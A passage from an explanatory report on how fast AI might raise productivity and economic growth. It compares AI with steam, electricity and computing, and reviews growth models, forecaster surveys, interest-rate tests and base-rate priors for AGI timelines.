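| Computing and communications, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam power's main boost to productivity came about 80 years after Watt's engine. Early steam engines burned too much coal to compete widely with water wheels. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century did with five. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of Britain's steam power.

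In the 1970s and 1980s, when economists were complaining that they couldn't find computing's effect on productivity, it was already adding more than steam ever did. Crafts suggests that the real paradox may be how much people expected. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as better factory layouts. They also slightly exaggerate computing's lead because of differences in how statisticians measure quality. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, concludes that if AI follows the pattern of computing, its gains may come sooner than those of steam or electricity, though not necessarily on the scale optimists expect.

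### How long countries take to adopt

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, across 166 countries. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and a country's first real use of it. They inferred it from the shape of each country's usage curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a curve that is still steep suggests a late start. They date the invention of steam and motor ships to a US patent of 1788, and estimate that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

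The average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years, and the median was 35. Comin and Hobijn's 2010 version gives an average of 45. Nearly a third of the 2008 estimates were implausible because they implied that a country adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. The averages exclude these estimates.

The 45-year average combines rich countries with poor ones and telegraphs with cellphones, so it isn't a forecast for AI. Newer technologies have spread much faster. The lag between invention and adoption was, on average, 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later. At that pace a 15-year lag would disappear in 35 years, so the trend can't continue for long.

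*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the data to 31 technologies and found that the lag fell from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented since 2000. But developing economies used these technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced ones, so a country can get a technology early and still make little use of it. Neither study measures how long productivity takes to rise after a country adopts a technology.

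### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow this pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they class AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology, by which they mean that it will transform the economy over decades and that people can stay in control of it. They separate four stages, and a slide presentation of the same title by Narayanan gives each one a measure and something that slows it down.

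| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of users' gains | Unreliability and unfinished details |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Reorganization | Extreme personalization | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms |

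The argument rests on several premises:

- **AI changes the economy only through use.** A better model has no effect on a hospital that hasn't adopted it.
- **Test scores overstate usefulness.** GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers don't answer exam questions all day. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, a careful breakdown of the argument, quotes another of its examples, a sepsis-warning tool that looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.
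- **AI must learn many jobs by doing them.** The program AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken decades, because developers have to test each improvement on real roads.
- **People and organizations change slowly.** In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125–0.875%, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive.
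- **AI can't improve its way past these limits.** Liability, regulation and customers' habits are outside the system, so a better design doesn't remove them.
- **On most important work, AI won't far surpass trained people.** Narayanan and Kapoor predict this specifically for forecasting events such as elections and for persuading people to act against their own interests.

The third premise matters most for forecasting dates. If most work is like driving, each round of AI progress has to wait for a round of adoption. If most work is like chess, AI could become very capable before many people use it. AI's proofs in 2026 suggest that mathematics is closer to chess, but they provide little evidence about nursing or sales.

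In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they think AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, and stress that they don't expect progress to stall. They expected 2027 to look much like 2025 but declined to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think the outcome depends on what people choose. That makes their argument partly advice and harder to test as a forecast. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

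### What changed in November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research nonprofit, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how quickly that transformation happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor's biggest change is in how they treat AI that automates AI research. In 2025 they barely discussed it, because they thought the field was nowhere close and that outside bottlenecks would limit the effects anyway. Measuring progress toward it is now the first item on the new group's agenda. They still doubt that it is near, partly because reviewers rejected the agents' papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues.

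Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. The researchers want to know whether computer simulations or different rules could make testing faster. The forecast of "decades" is therefore less fixed than it sounds, because if regulators shortened trials, AI would affect medicine sooner even if its capabilities stayed the same.

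This is more a change of emphasis than a retreat. The 2025 essay already compared AI to electricity and made the same claim about what sets the pace.

### Why AI might spread faster

Some of what delayed electricity doesn't apply to AI. Utilities had to build power stations and string wires before most factories could run motors. AI developers need enormous new data centers, but their customers can mostly use the phones, computers and networks they already have.

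Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers can now put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people almost instantly, but they argue that this has probably sped up adoption only slightly, because distribution is only one step. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day.

AI might also help companies adopt it. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can write the code that connects it to a company's old software, read the manuals and train the staff. Newman suggests that AI could adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies required firms to restructure jobs around them. Startups and lightly regulated countries might adopt AI quickly and outcompete everyone else.

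The argument that AI will take over the work of adoption addresses the slowest stage, but there is little evidence for it so far. Much of what a company knows isn't written down, and an AI agent can't take legal responsibility for a decision. OpenAI still sends its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models. If AI were taking over this work, each new customer should need less of that help.

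*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's first effects are gradual, this would not show that it will behave like earlier technologies later on. This is correct, but slow early results don't support predictions of a fast transition either.

### Where adoption is almost immediate

AI companies' own research is where AI is most likely to be adopted without a long delay. The developers are also the users, their work is already on computers, and they can start using a new model months before the public can. METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress is consistent with this.

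If AI labs adopt their own models quickly, AI research may be an exception to the rule that further invention has to wait for wide adoption. Models could improve through several generations while hospitals were still testing the first. But fast adoption doesn't give a lab more chips for experiments or better judgment about which experiments to run. AI companies also need money from slower adopters, because customers and investors have to pay for the data centers.

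Programmers elsewhere have adopted AI quickly too. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI helped write about a third of new software functions in the United States by the end of 2024. GitHub had launched its Copilot coding assistant two and a half years earlier.

### Much more code, a little more software

Software is therefore a good test of whether rapid adoption leads to more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The gains from AI shrank at each step toward a finished product.

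| Activity after adopting AI tools | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by up to 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because the 180% includes agents that work on their own, which can't release software directly, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Without these agents, commits rose by 140%.

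Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They estimate that more code is a poor substitute for that effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean no substitution at all. A simplified version of their model, with equal weight on each input, is

output = (0.5 × *C*^−3 + 0.5 × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

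where *C* is code, *H* is human effort and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. To get more, people have to work faster at the later steps or AI has to take them over.

The market may be another bottleneck. More new apps appeared in three of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study also doesn't cover most software that companies build for internal use, where some of the largest gains could be.

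These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how bottlenecks work, but support their view of speed less clearly. Releases rose 30% within about four years of the first widely used tool, far faster than any gain factories got from electric motors.

### The figures in late 2026

AI adoption has been broad but often shallow. The US Census Bureau found that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in late 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025, including firms that used it very little. Most doctors reported using AI in 2024, but only 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

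By the end of 2025, AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks, and Todd thinks his forecast of 12% by 2027 could still be right. If AI makes assisted work 25% more productive, the total gain would be about 1.4%, or just under half a percentage point a year over the three years since ChatGPT came out. AI could already be adding about two-thirds as much to annual productivity growth as computing did in 1974–1990, and the effect would still be hard to see in national statistics.

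Personal assistants offer a more direct test. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. Meta's chief executive said in October 2026 that over 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its assistant within a month and a half, according to CNA. That is fast deployment, but the number of accounts doesn't show how much people rely on the assistant.

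Revenue is better evidence of use, because customers are paying. By July, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion a year, about 0.3% of US output. Steam's share of British income was close to that in 1800–1830, and took most of the century to reach 2.2%. If AI revenue doubled every year, it would reach that share in about three years. But such growth isn't guaranteed. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's revenue rate had hardly changed in two months, although the company says it is growing rapidly.

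Data on the wider economy give less support to the idea of a fast transition. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November, helped by investment in AI. But building data centers raises output whether or not the AI in them makes anyone more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range of growth over the past two years. Output per hour grew faster, at 2.4% a year, during the computing boom of 1996–2001.

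Evidence on young workers is mixed:

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- In France, the Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it saw no clear fall in total headcount.
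- In Canada, Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to other causes.

Employers can hire fewer beginners long before they reorganize their work. So even if AI caused the whole American gap, it would be an early effect on jobs and wouldn't show that productivity was about to surge.

### What would tell the two apart?

Productivity figures that show little effect from AI in 2026 are weak evidence about how fast it will change the economy, because even people who think AGI could come soon, such as Todd, expected them. If AI takes as long as electricity did, about 40 years, its main boost to productivity would come around 2062, counting from ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Computing took about 25 years to get from the first microprocessor to the boom of the late 1990s, and the same delay would put AI's boost around 2047.

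Past technologies give a rough threshold for judging whether AI's boost to productivity is unusually large. If US productivity would grow 1.5% a year without AI, adding the 1.8 points that computing contributed in its best years gives 3.3%. Growth well above that for several years would imply a larger boost than steam or computing produced. These thresholds are judgments, but they are specific enough to check.

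| Growth in US output per hour | Timing | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| About 2% a year | Through 2035 | No fast transition so far, though a delayed boost is still possible |
| 2.5–3.5% a year for a decade | Starting by the early 2030s | An ordinary general-purpose technology, but quicker than electricity |
| Above 4% a year for five years | Starting before 2032 | A faster transition than steam or computing produced |

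At 4% annual growth, output per hour would rise 22% in five years, compared with 10% at 2%. One good year wouldn't be enough, because productivity often jumps as an economy recovers from a recession. The gains would also have to appear well beyond the AI industry. From 1996 to 2001, over 40% of computing's contribution came from the industry that made the equipment. Even 4% growth would be far below the tenfold acceleration that many forecasters mean by transformative AI.

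Software data should show AI's economic effect earlier than national statistics. If a repeat of Demirer and colleagues' study found releases and actual use growing nearly as fast as the amount of code, AI would be overcoming the bottlenecks that now hold it back. If the amount of code kept multiplying while releases stayed about 30% higher, better models alone would be unlikely to bring a productivity surge by 2032.

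## Could AI raise economic growth as much as farming and industry did?

US productivity figures so far show nothing like a tenfold acceleration in growth. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 (Davidson, 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*), so a tenfold acceleration would mean about 30% a year. The argument that AI could cause this comes from growth theory. Many economists who doubt it use similar equations but assume that some essential work will be hard to automate.

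### Why scarce labor limits growth

A simple production function relates an economy's output to its workers and capital:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

Here *Y* is output, *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *A* is productivity, which rises as people find better ways of doing things. If capital doubles but the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 23%. Quadrupling capital raises it by 52%. Each additional machine adds less output than the one before because there are no additional workers to run it.

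If capital and labor both double, output doubles. Rich societies can't buy more workers the way they buy machines, but AI that could do any job would remove this limit. Companies could spend part of their output on more AI workers, who would produce more output to pay for still more. Labor and capital would grow together, so extra capital would not lose its value for lack of workers.

That alone gives steady growth, which could be very fast. Growth accelerates if some of the AI workers do research and raise *A*, because doubling labor and capital then more than doubles output. Karnofsky expects AI to restore this loop between wealth and ideas, and Davidson's full report for Coefficient Giving relies on it too.

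Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculate how strong the feedback must be for growth to accelerate. New ideas get harder to find, which slows the feedback. Using a published estimate of how much harder, they find that growth would still accelerate if doubling every machine, building and AI worker raised output by at least 60%. A second copy of every factory and its staff should produce about as much as the first, so this condition is fairly easy to meet, but only if AI can replace workers everywhere.

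### What would an AI worker have to cost?

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate that output could grow by 30% a year with no new technology at all, if AI workers were cheap enough. The highest affordable cost is

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that society invests. They estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, an AI that needed the same amount of computation would cost about $15,000, so investing 20% of output would be enough. Many Western countries have saved that much.

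If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is also plausible, the cost is $150,000 and society would have to invest everything it produced. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that buying huge numbers of chips wouldn't raise their price. The second assumption looks doubtful because, by the same estimate, all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the US labor force.

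Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century. They report that Davidson gave explosive growth about a 30% chance if developers build sufficiently advanced AI.

### The work that AI can't do

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones explain how growth could stay ordinary even if AI did almost everything. As some goods become cheap, spending shifts to whatever is still expensive to produce, an effect the economist William Baumol described in 1967. For example, machines made food cheap, so people now spend a small share of their income on it, and further progress in farming adds very little to total growth. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

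In one version of their model, firms automate a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation, but growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential. The same can happen in research if scientists still have to do some steps themselves.

Suppose AI makes 80% of all work instantaneous, while the other 20% is indispensable and takes as long as before. Output then rises at most fivefold, just as automating only the engineering could make a research project at most five times as fast. That is growth of about 17% a year if spread over ten years, or about 5.5% a year over thirty. Growth would reach 30% a year only if the whole change happened in about six years, and it would fall back afterward.

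The fivefold limit assumes that every product needs as much of the remaining work as before. If firms can use more of the automated work and less of the rest, output can rise further. The elasticity of substitution measures this flexibility, and Demirer and colleagues estimated it for code and human effort. If this elasticity is below one, every task remains essential. How much output rises also depends on whether the people whose work AI took over can switch to the remaining tasks.

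| Elasticity between tasks | Output if freed workers and machines sit idle | Output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 5 times |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 5 times | 25 times |

The middle column uses a formula from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, and the last column uses one from Erdil and Besiroglu. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but those are for capital and labor across the whole economy. When labor becomes expensive, firms automate more tasks, so the economy as a whole can look more flexible than the tasks within it. This is a reason to prefer a figure nearer 0.3.

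Using that figure, and assuming that the workers AI replaces stay idle, Jones and Tonetti find that total output would rise by only 18% if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which earns a third of US output. If AI became infinitely productive only at software, which is about 2% of the economy, total output would rise by less than 1%.

### How slowly could growth accelerate?

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above the old trend. In a faster version, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. But if people must always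 do even 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

Their estimate of past automation is shaky. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, and call this a "heroic measurement." Their main estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

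*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that the risks could arrive before the large gains. Growth takes off only after AI automates the vast majority of the economy's weak links, but an AI that is superhuman only at programming could help someone hack the financial system.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so low

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) expects AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving. According to MIT Sloan, he starts from research suggesting that AI could replace or assist nearly 20% of US tasks, and assumes that firms could profitably use it for about a quarter of those. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts that share at 23%. Taking 23% of 20% gives 4.6% of all work, so the 0.66% figure implies an average cost saving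 of about 14%.

The estimate is low mainly because AI's only effect in the calculation is to make a small set of existing tasks somewhat cheaper. According to the critique, Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the channels that matter most. Even if AI halved the cost of half of all work, the formula would give a gain of 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year. No plausible inputs could produce explosive growth, because the formula includes no feedback into research or into making more AI workers.

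Near-term estimates still depend on the inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his figure.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs in economic data that growth was about to take off. In his model, whether it does depends on how easily information technology can replace conventional inputs such as labor. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation that sets this elasticity of substitution at 1.25. Because the elasticity is above one, no kind of work is essential, and growth accelerates even though technology improves at a constant 10% a year.

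Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, and in an earlier version of the paper the data contradicted four of them. One was that productivity growth would be rising, but it was slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he concluded that a takeoff was not near, meaning not before 2100.

Another of his tests is whether capital's share of income is approaching 100%, as it would if machines were replacing workers everywhere. In US private business, that share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti's figures. At that pace, it would reach 100% around 2170.

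These tests are better at confirming a takeoff than at predicting one. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy whose growth eventually explodes looks the same for 75 years as one whose growth never does. Nordhaus's data also predate today's AI, so they can't show whether today's AI substitutes for labor more easily than earlier software did.

### Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI development and the economy affect each other. In the model, investment in chips and algorithms increases effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks and lets companies run more digital workers on each task. Output rises, and society reinvests part of it in AI. Users can change the settings online to see results for different scenarios.

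The most important setting is how much effective compute it would take to automate everything. Nobody knows this, as the biological anchors forecast showed. *GATE* also assumes that a benevolent planner makes all investment decisions and, by default, knows exactly what AI will be able to do. Real investors might wait until the returns are clearer, which would delay automation. An optional setting adds this uncertainty.

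The documentation lists other simplifications. *GATE* leaves out shortages of training data and treats the economy as a fixed list of tasks. It assumes that workers who lose their jobs to AI either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labor force for good, and the table above shows how much this choice can matter. On the other hand, *GATE* omits technological progress unrelated to AI, and this omission would make its growth rates too low.

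### What economists and other groups forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked five groups to forecast US growth, given three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
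- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them, and can shorten years of research to months or days.

On average, economists gave these scenarios chances of 39%, 47% and 14%. Their median forecasts of annual growth for 2025–2029 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. The next table compares each group's overall forecast with its forecast for rapid progress. The AI experts work at AI companies or on AI policy.

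| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists most often attributed their modest figures to slow adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also expected an aging population, less immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centers to hold growth back. Some thought that very rapid progress could reduce output by causing unrest or driving people out of work. Their overall forecast is still more optimistic than most official ones, and well above what a model like Acemoglu's would suggest. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025)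 uses his framework, and Karger and colleagues report that it projects a gain in output of only 1.5% by 2035.

The economists' forecasts imply that rapid progress would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. This is a surprisingly small gain from AI that can do most mental and physical work for the same cost as humans, and not much more than the 18% that Jones and Tonetti calculate for automating a third of the economy. Slow adoption could explain a small gain in the first ten years, but by 2050 firms would have had two decades to adopt the technology. Unless the economists didn't fully imagine the scenario, they must expect extremely slow adoption or very restrictive bottlenecks.

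Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied too heavily on past growth, which the survey displayed prominently. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists were from the group of well-known economists.

Differences in how fast the surveyed economists expected AI to improve accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in their forecasts of growth up to 2030, while differences in what they expected a given level of AI to do to the economy accounted for 16%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The 0.3% figure may be too low, because economists who chose "rapid" could have had very different systems in mind, from AI that barely meets the description to AI far beyond it.

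### What advocates of fast growth reply

Erdil and Besiroglu's main reply is that most objections lack numbers. Land, energy and regulation will all limit growth at some point, but a list of obstacles doesn't show whether the limit is 4% a year or 40%. They think regulation is one of the more serious obstacles but unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because any country that allowed AI would gain so much. Between the 1780s and 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving, but smugglers took both abroad.

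They also argue that AI doesn't have to automate everything. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 90% of tasks would raise output 100-fold if all other resources moved to the remaining 10%. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, and if no resources moved, the increase would be only 2.7-fold. Both calculations assume unlimited output on the automated tasks, which would take far more chips than exist.

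One superforecaster in Karger and colleagues' survey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. That rate would make the economy about 260 times as large after 20 years, compared with twice as large at 3.5% a year. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the same forecaster argues that even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario is too slow because automation will come sooner than they assume. Growth at that rate would also require factories, mines and power plants to expand very quickly, so it depends on capable robots as much as on better software.

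*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, the tasks that limit total output. Both sides could be right about different kinds of AI. If people remain essential to a fifth of all work, these bottlenecks should be the main limit on growth. If AI and robots can do that fifth too, the economists' own models allow explosive growth. The survey's "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at "most" tasks, doesn't specify which of these cases participants should imagine.

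### Do interest rates show that investors expect it?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test in January 2023 that uses market prices instead of a survey. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and more reason to borrow and spend now. So do people who expect to die in an AI catastrophe. Lenders would have to offer higher interest to attract savings, so either belief should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A common way to write this is

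real interest rate = *ρ* + *δ* + *γ* × *g*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth in what they consume, and *γ* is how quickly extra spending loses its value to them as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% gives 31%. A 10% yearly chance of extinction with ordinary growth gives 13%.

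Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Their academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the same argument.

The test is less sensitive than it appears from the 31% figure, because investors are uncertain. Suppose they see a 50% chance that AI will make everyone either extremely rich or dead well before a 30-year bond matures. The bond's payout would be worth almost nothing to them in either case, so they would pay about half as much for it today. That would raise its yearly yield by only 2.3 percentage points. A 20% chance would raise it by 0.7 points.

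Yields on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from about 1.5% in early 2023 to about 2.5% in 2025. If expectations about AI had caused the whole increase, it would correspond to a rise of roughly 26 percentage points in the chance of such a change. But heavy government borrowing could also explain the increase, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

There are also several objections to the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth can take different forms. If AI creates valuable new products, such as treatments that extend life, people may save more to buy them, which would push interest rates down. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs also have a reason to save more, even if they expect the economy to boom. And people who fear extinction may not spend heavily, since they would regret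 it if they survived.

Investors who think the market is wrong may not be able to correct it. They would have to bet large sums on rising rates, possibly for years, and they couldn't collect their winnings if the catastrophe came.

Shorter-term bonds are a better test of the earliest forecasts. A 50% chance of such a transformation well within ten years should add about seven percentage points to the yield on a ten-year bond. Ten-year inflation-protected bonds yielded only about 2% in 2025, so bond investors either gave such forecasts little weight or saw no good way to profit from them.

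## How should competing forecasts be weighed against each other?

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. LEAP's experts had forecast AGI that spring, and their median answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. Splitting the difference would ignore the reasons the two forecasts differ. A reader can do better in five steps:

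1. Match the definitions. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale, and most panelists have to agree that it exists. AI Futures would count a system that only its developer can use. That explains some of the gap, but hardly a decade of it.
2. Check how old the evidence is. LEAP's panelists answered months before METR reported on Anthropic.
3. Trace what each forecast rests on, because forecasts built on the same trend or report support each other less than they seem to.
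4. Look at each forecaster's record on related questions. Most of LEAP's panelists expected too little progress on benchmarks, and AI Futures' August model gave very little chance to the speedup its authors inferred in November.
5. Combine what remains. Start from a base rate, pool the forecasts, then update on any evidence they didn't use.

The last step takes some arithmetic.

### Starting from a base rate

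Nobody has built AGI, so there are no past cases to count. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) therefore treats each year of AI research as an attempt that either produces AGI or fails. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

The traditional method for such problems is Laplace's rule of succession, which he applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After *n* failures in a row, the rule gives the next attempt a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of success. If each year since the field's founding in 1956 counts as a failed attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020, which gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule would also have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

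Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible starting chance. If the chance in the first year was 1 in *N*, then after *n* failed years

chance in the next year = 1 / (*N* + *n*)

His central estimate for *N* is 300. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the next year is 1 in 370. The chance of ten more years without it is 369/379, which leaves about a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years. A second setting controls how much weight each failed year gets, but doubling that weight would lower the ten-year chance only to about 2.2%.

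Seventy years of failure to build AGI have lowered its estimated yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who thinks this record makes AGI very unlikely soon is mostly relying on a belief they could have held in 1956, that AGI would take centuries.

### Counting researchers or computing power

Counting calendar years treats 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same as 2026. Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in the total years researchers have worked on AI. He assumes that research effort in a typical field grows 4.3% a year and that AI's has grown about 11% a year, judging by the number of papers. Each calendar year of AI research then counts as about 2.5 years in a typical field, and the ten-year chance rises from 2.6% to about 5%.

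Counting increases in the computing power of the largest training run raises it further, because that has grown fastest. By Davidson's figures, it grew by about 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020. At fourfold growth a year, the next ten years would add another six, or a third as many attempts as in those 64 years. His 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were:

| What counts as an attempt | Low starting chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
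|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. The compute row is out of date, because his cautious scenario assumed that the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million, and GPT-4 had already cost more than that by 2023. But faster growth doesn't simply raise the estimate, because the extra attempts made since 2021 have also failed.

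### The choice of reference class

The starting chance of 1 in 300 comes from four reference classes, sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some way.

| Reference class | Starting chance it suggests | Davidson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1 in 300, or 1 in 50 on an optimistic reading | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
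| Other high-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

The obvious objection is that the choice of starting chance decides the answer. Davidson thinks it would be hard to justify a starting chance above 1 in 50 or below 1 in 3,000. After 70 years without success, those limits give chances of 7.8% and 0.3% for success in the next ten years. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's guide to the method, argues on LessWrong that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability, and calls the method useless.

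A commenter on the forum post *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that the same starting chance should apply to other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading. Davidson uses similar reasoning to set an upper limit on that chance. If researchers are pursuing ten transformative technologies and each has a 1 in 100 chance of arriving each year, about one should arrive every decade, at least twice as many as he expects.

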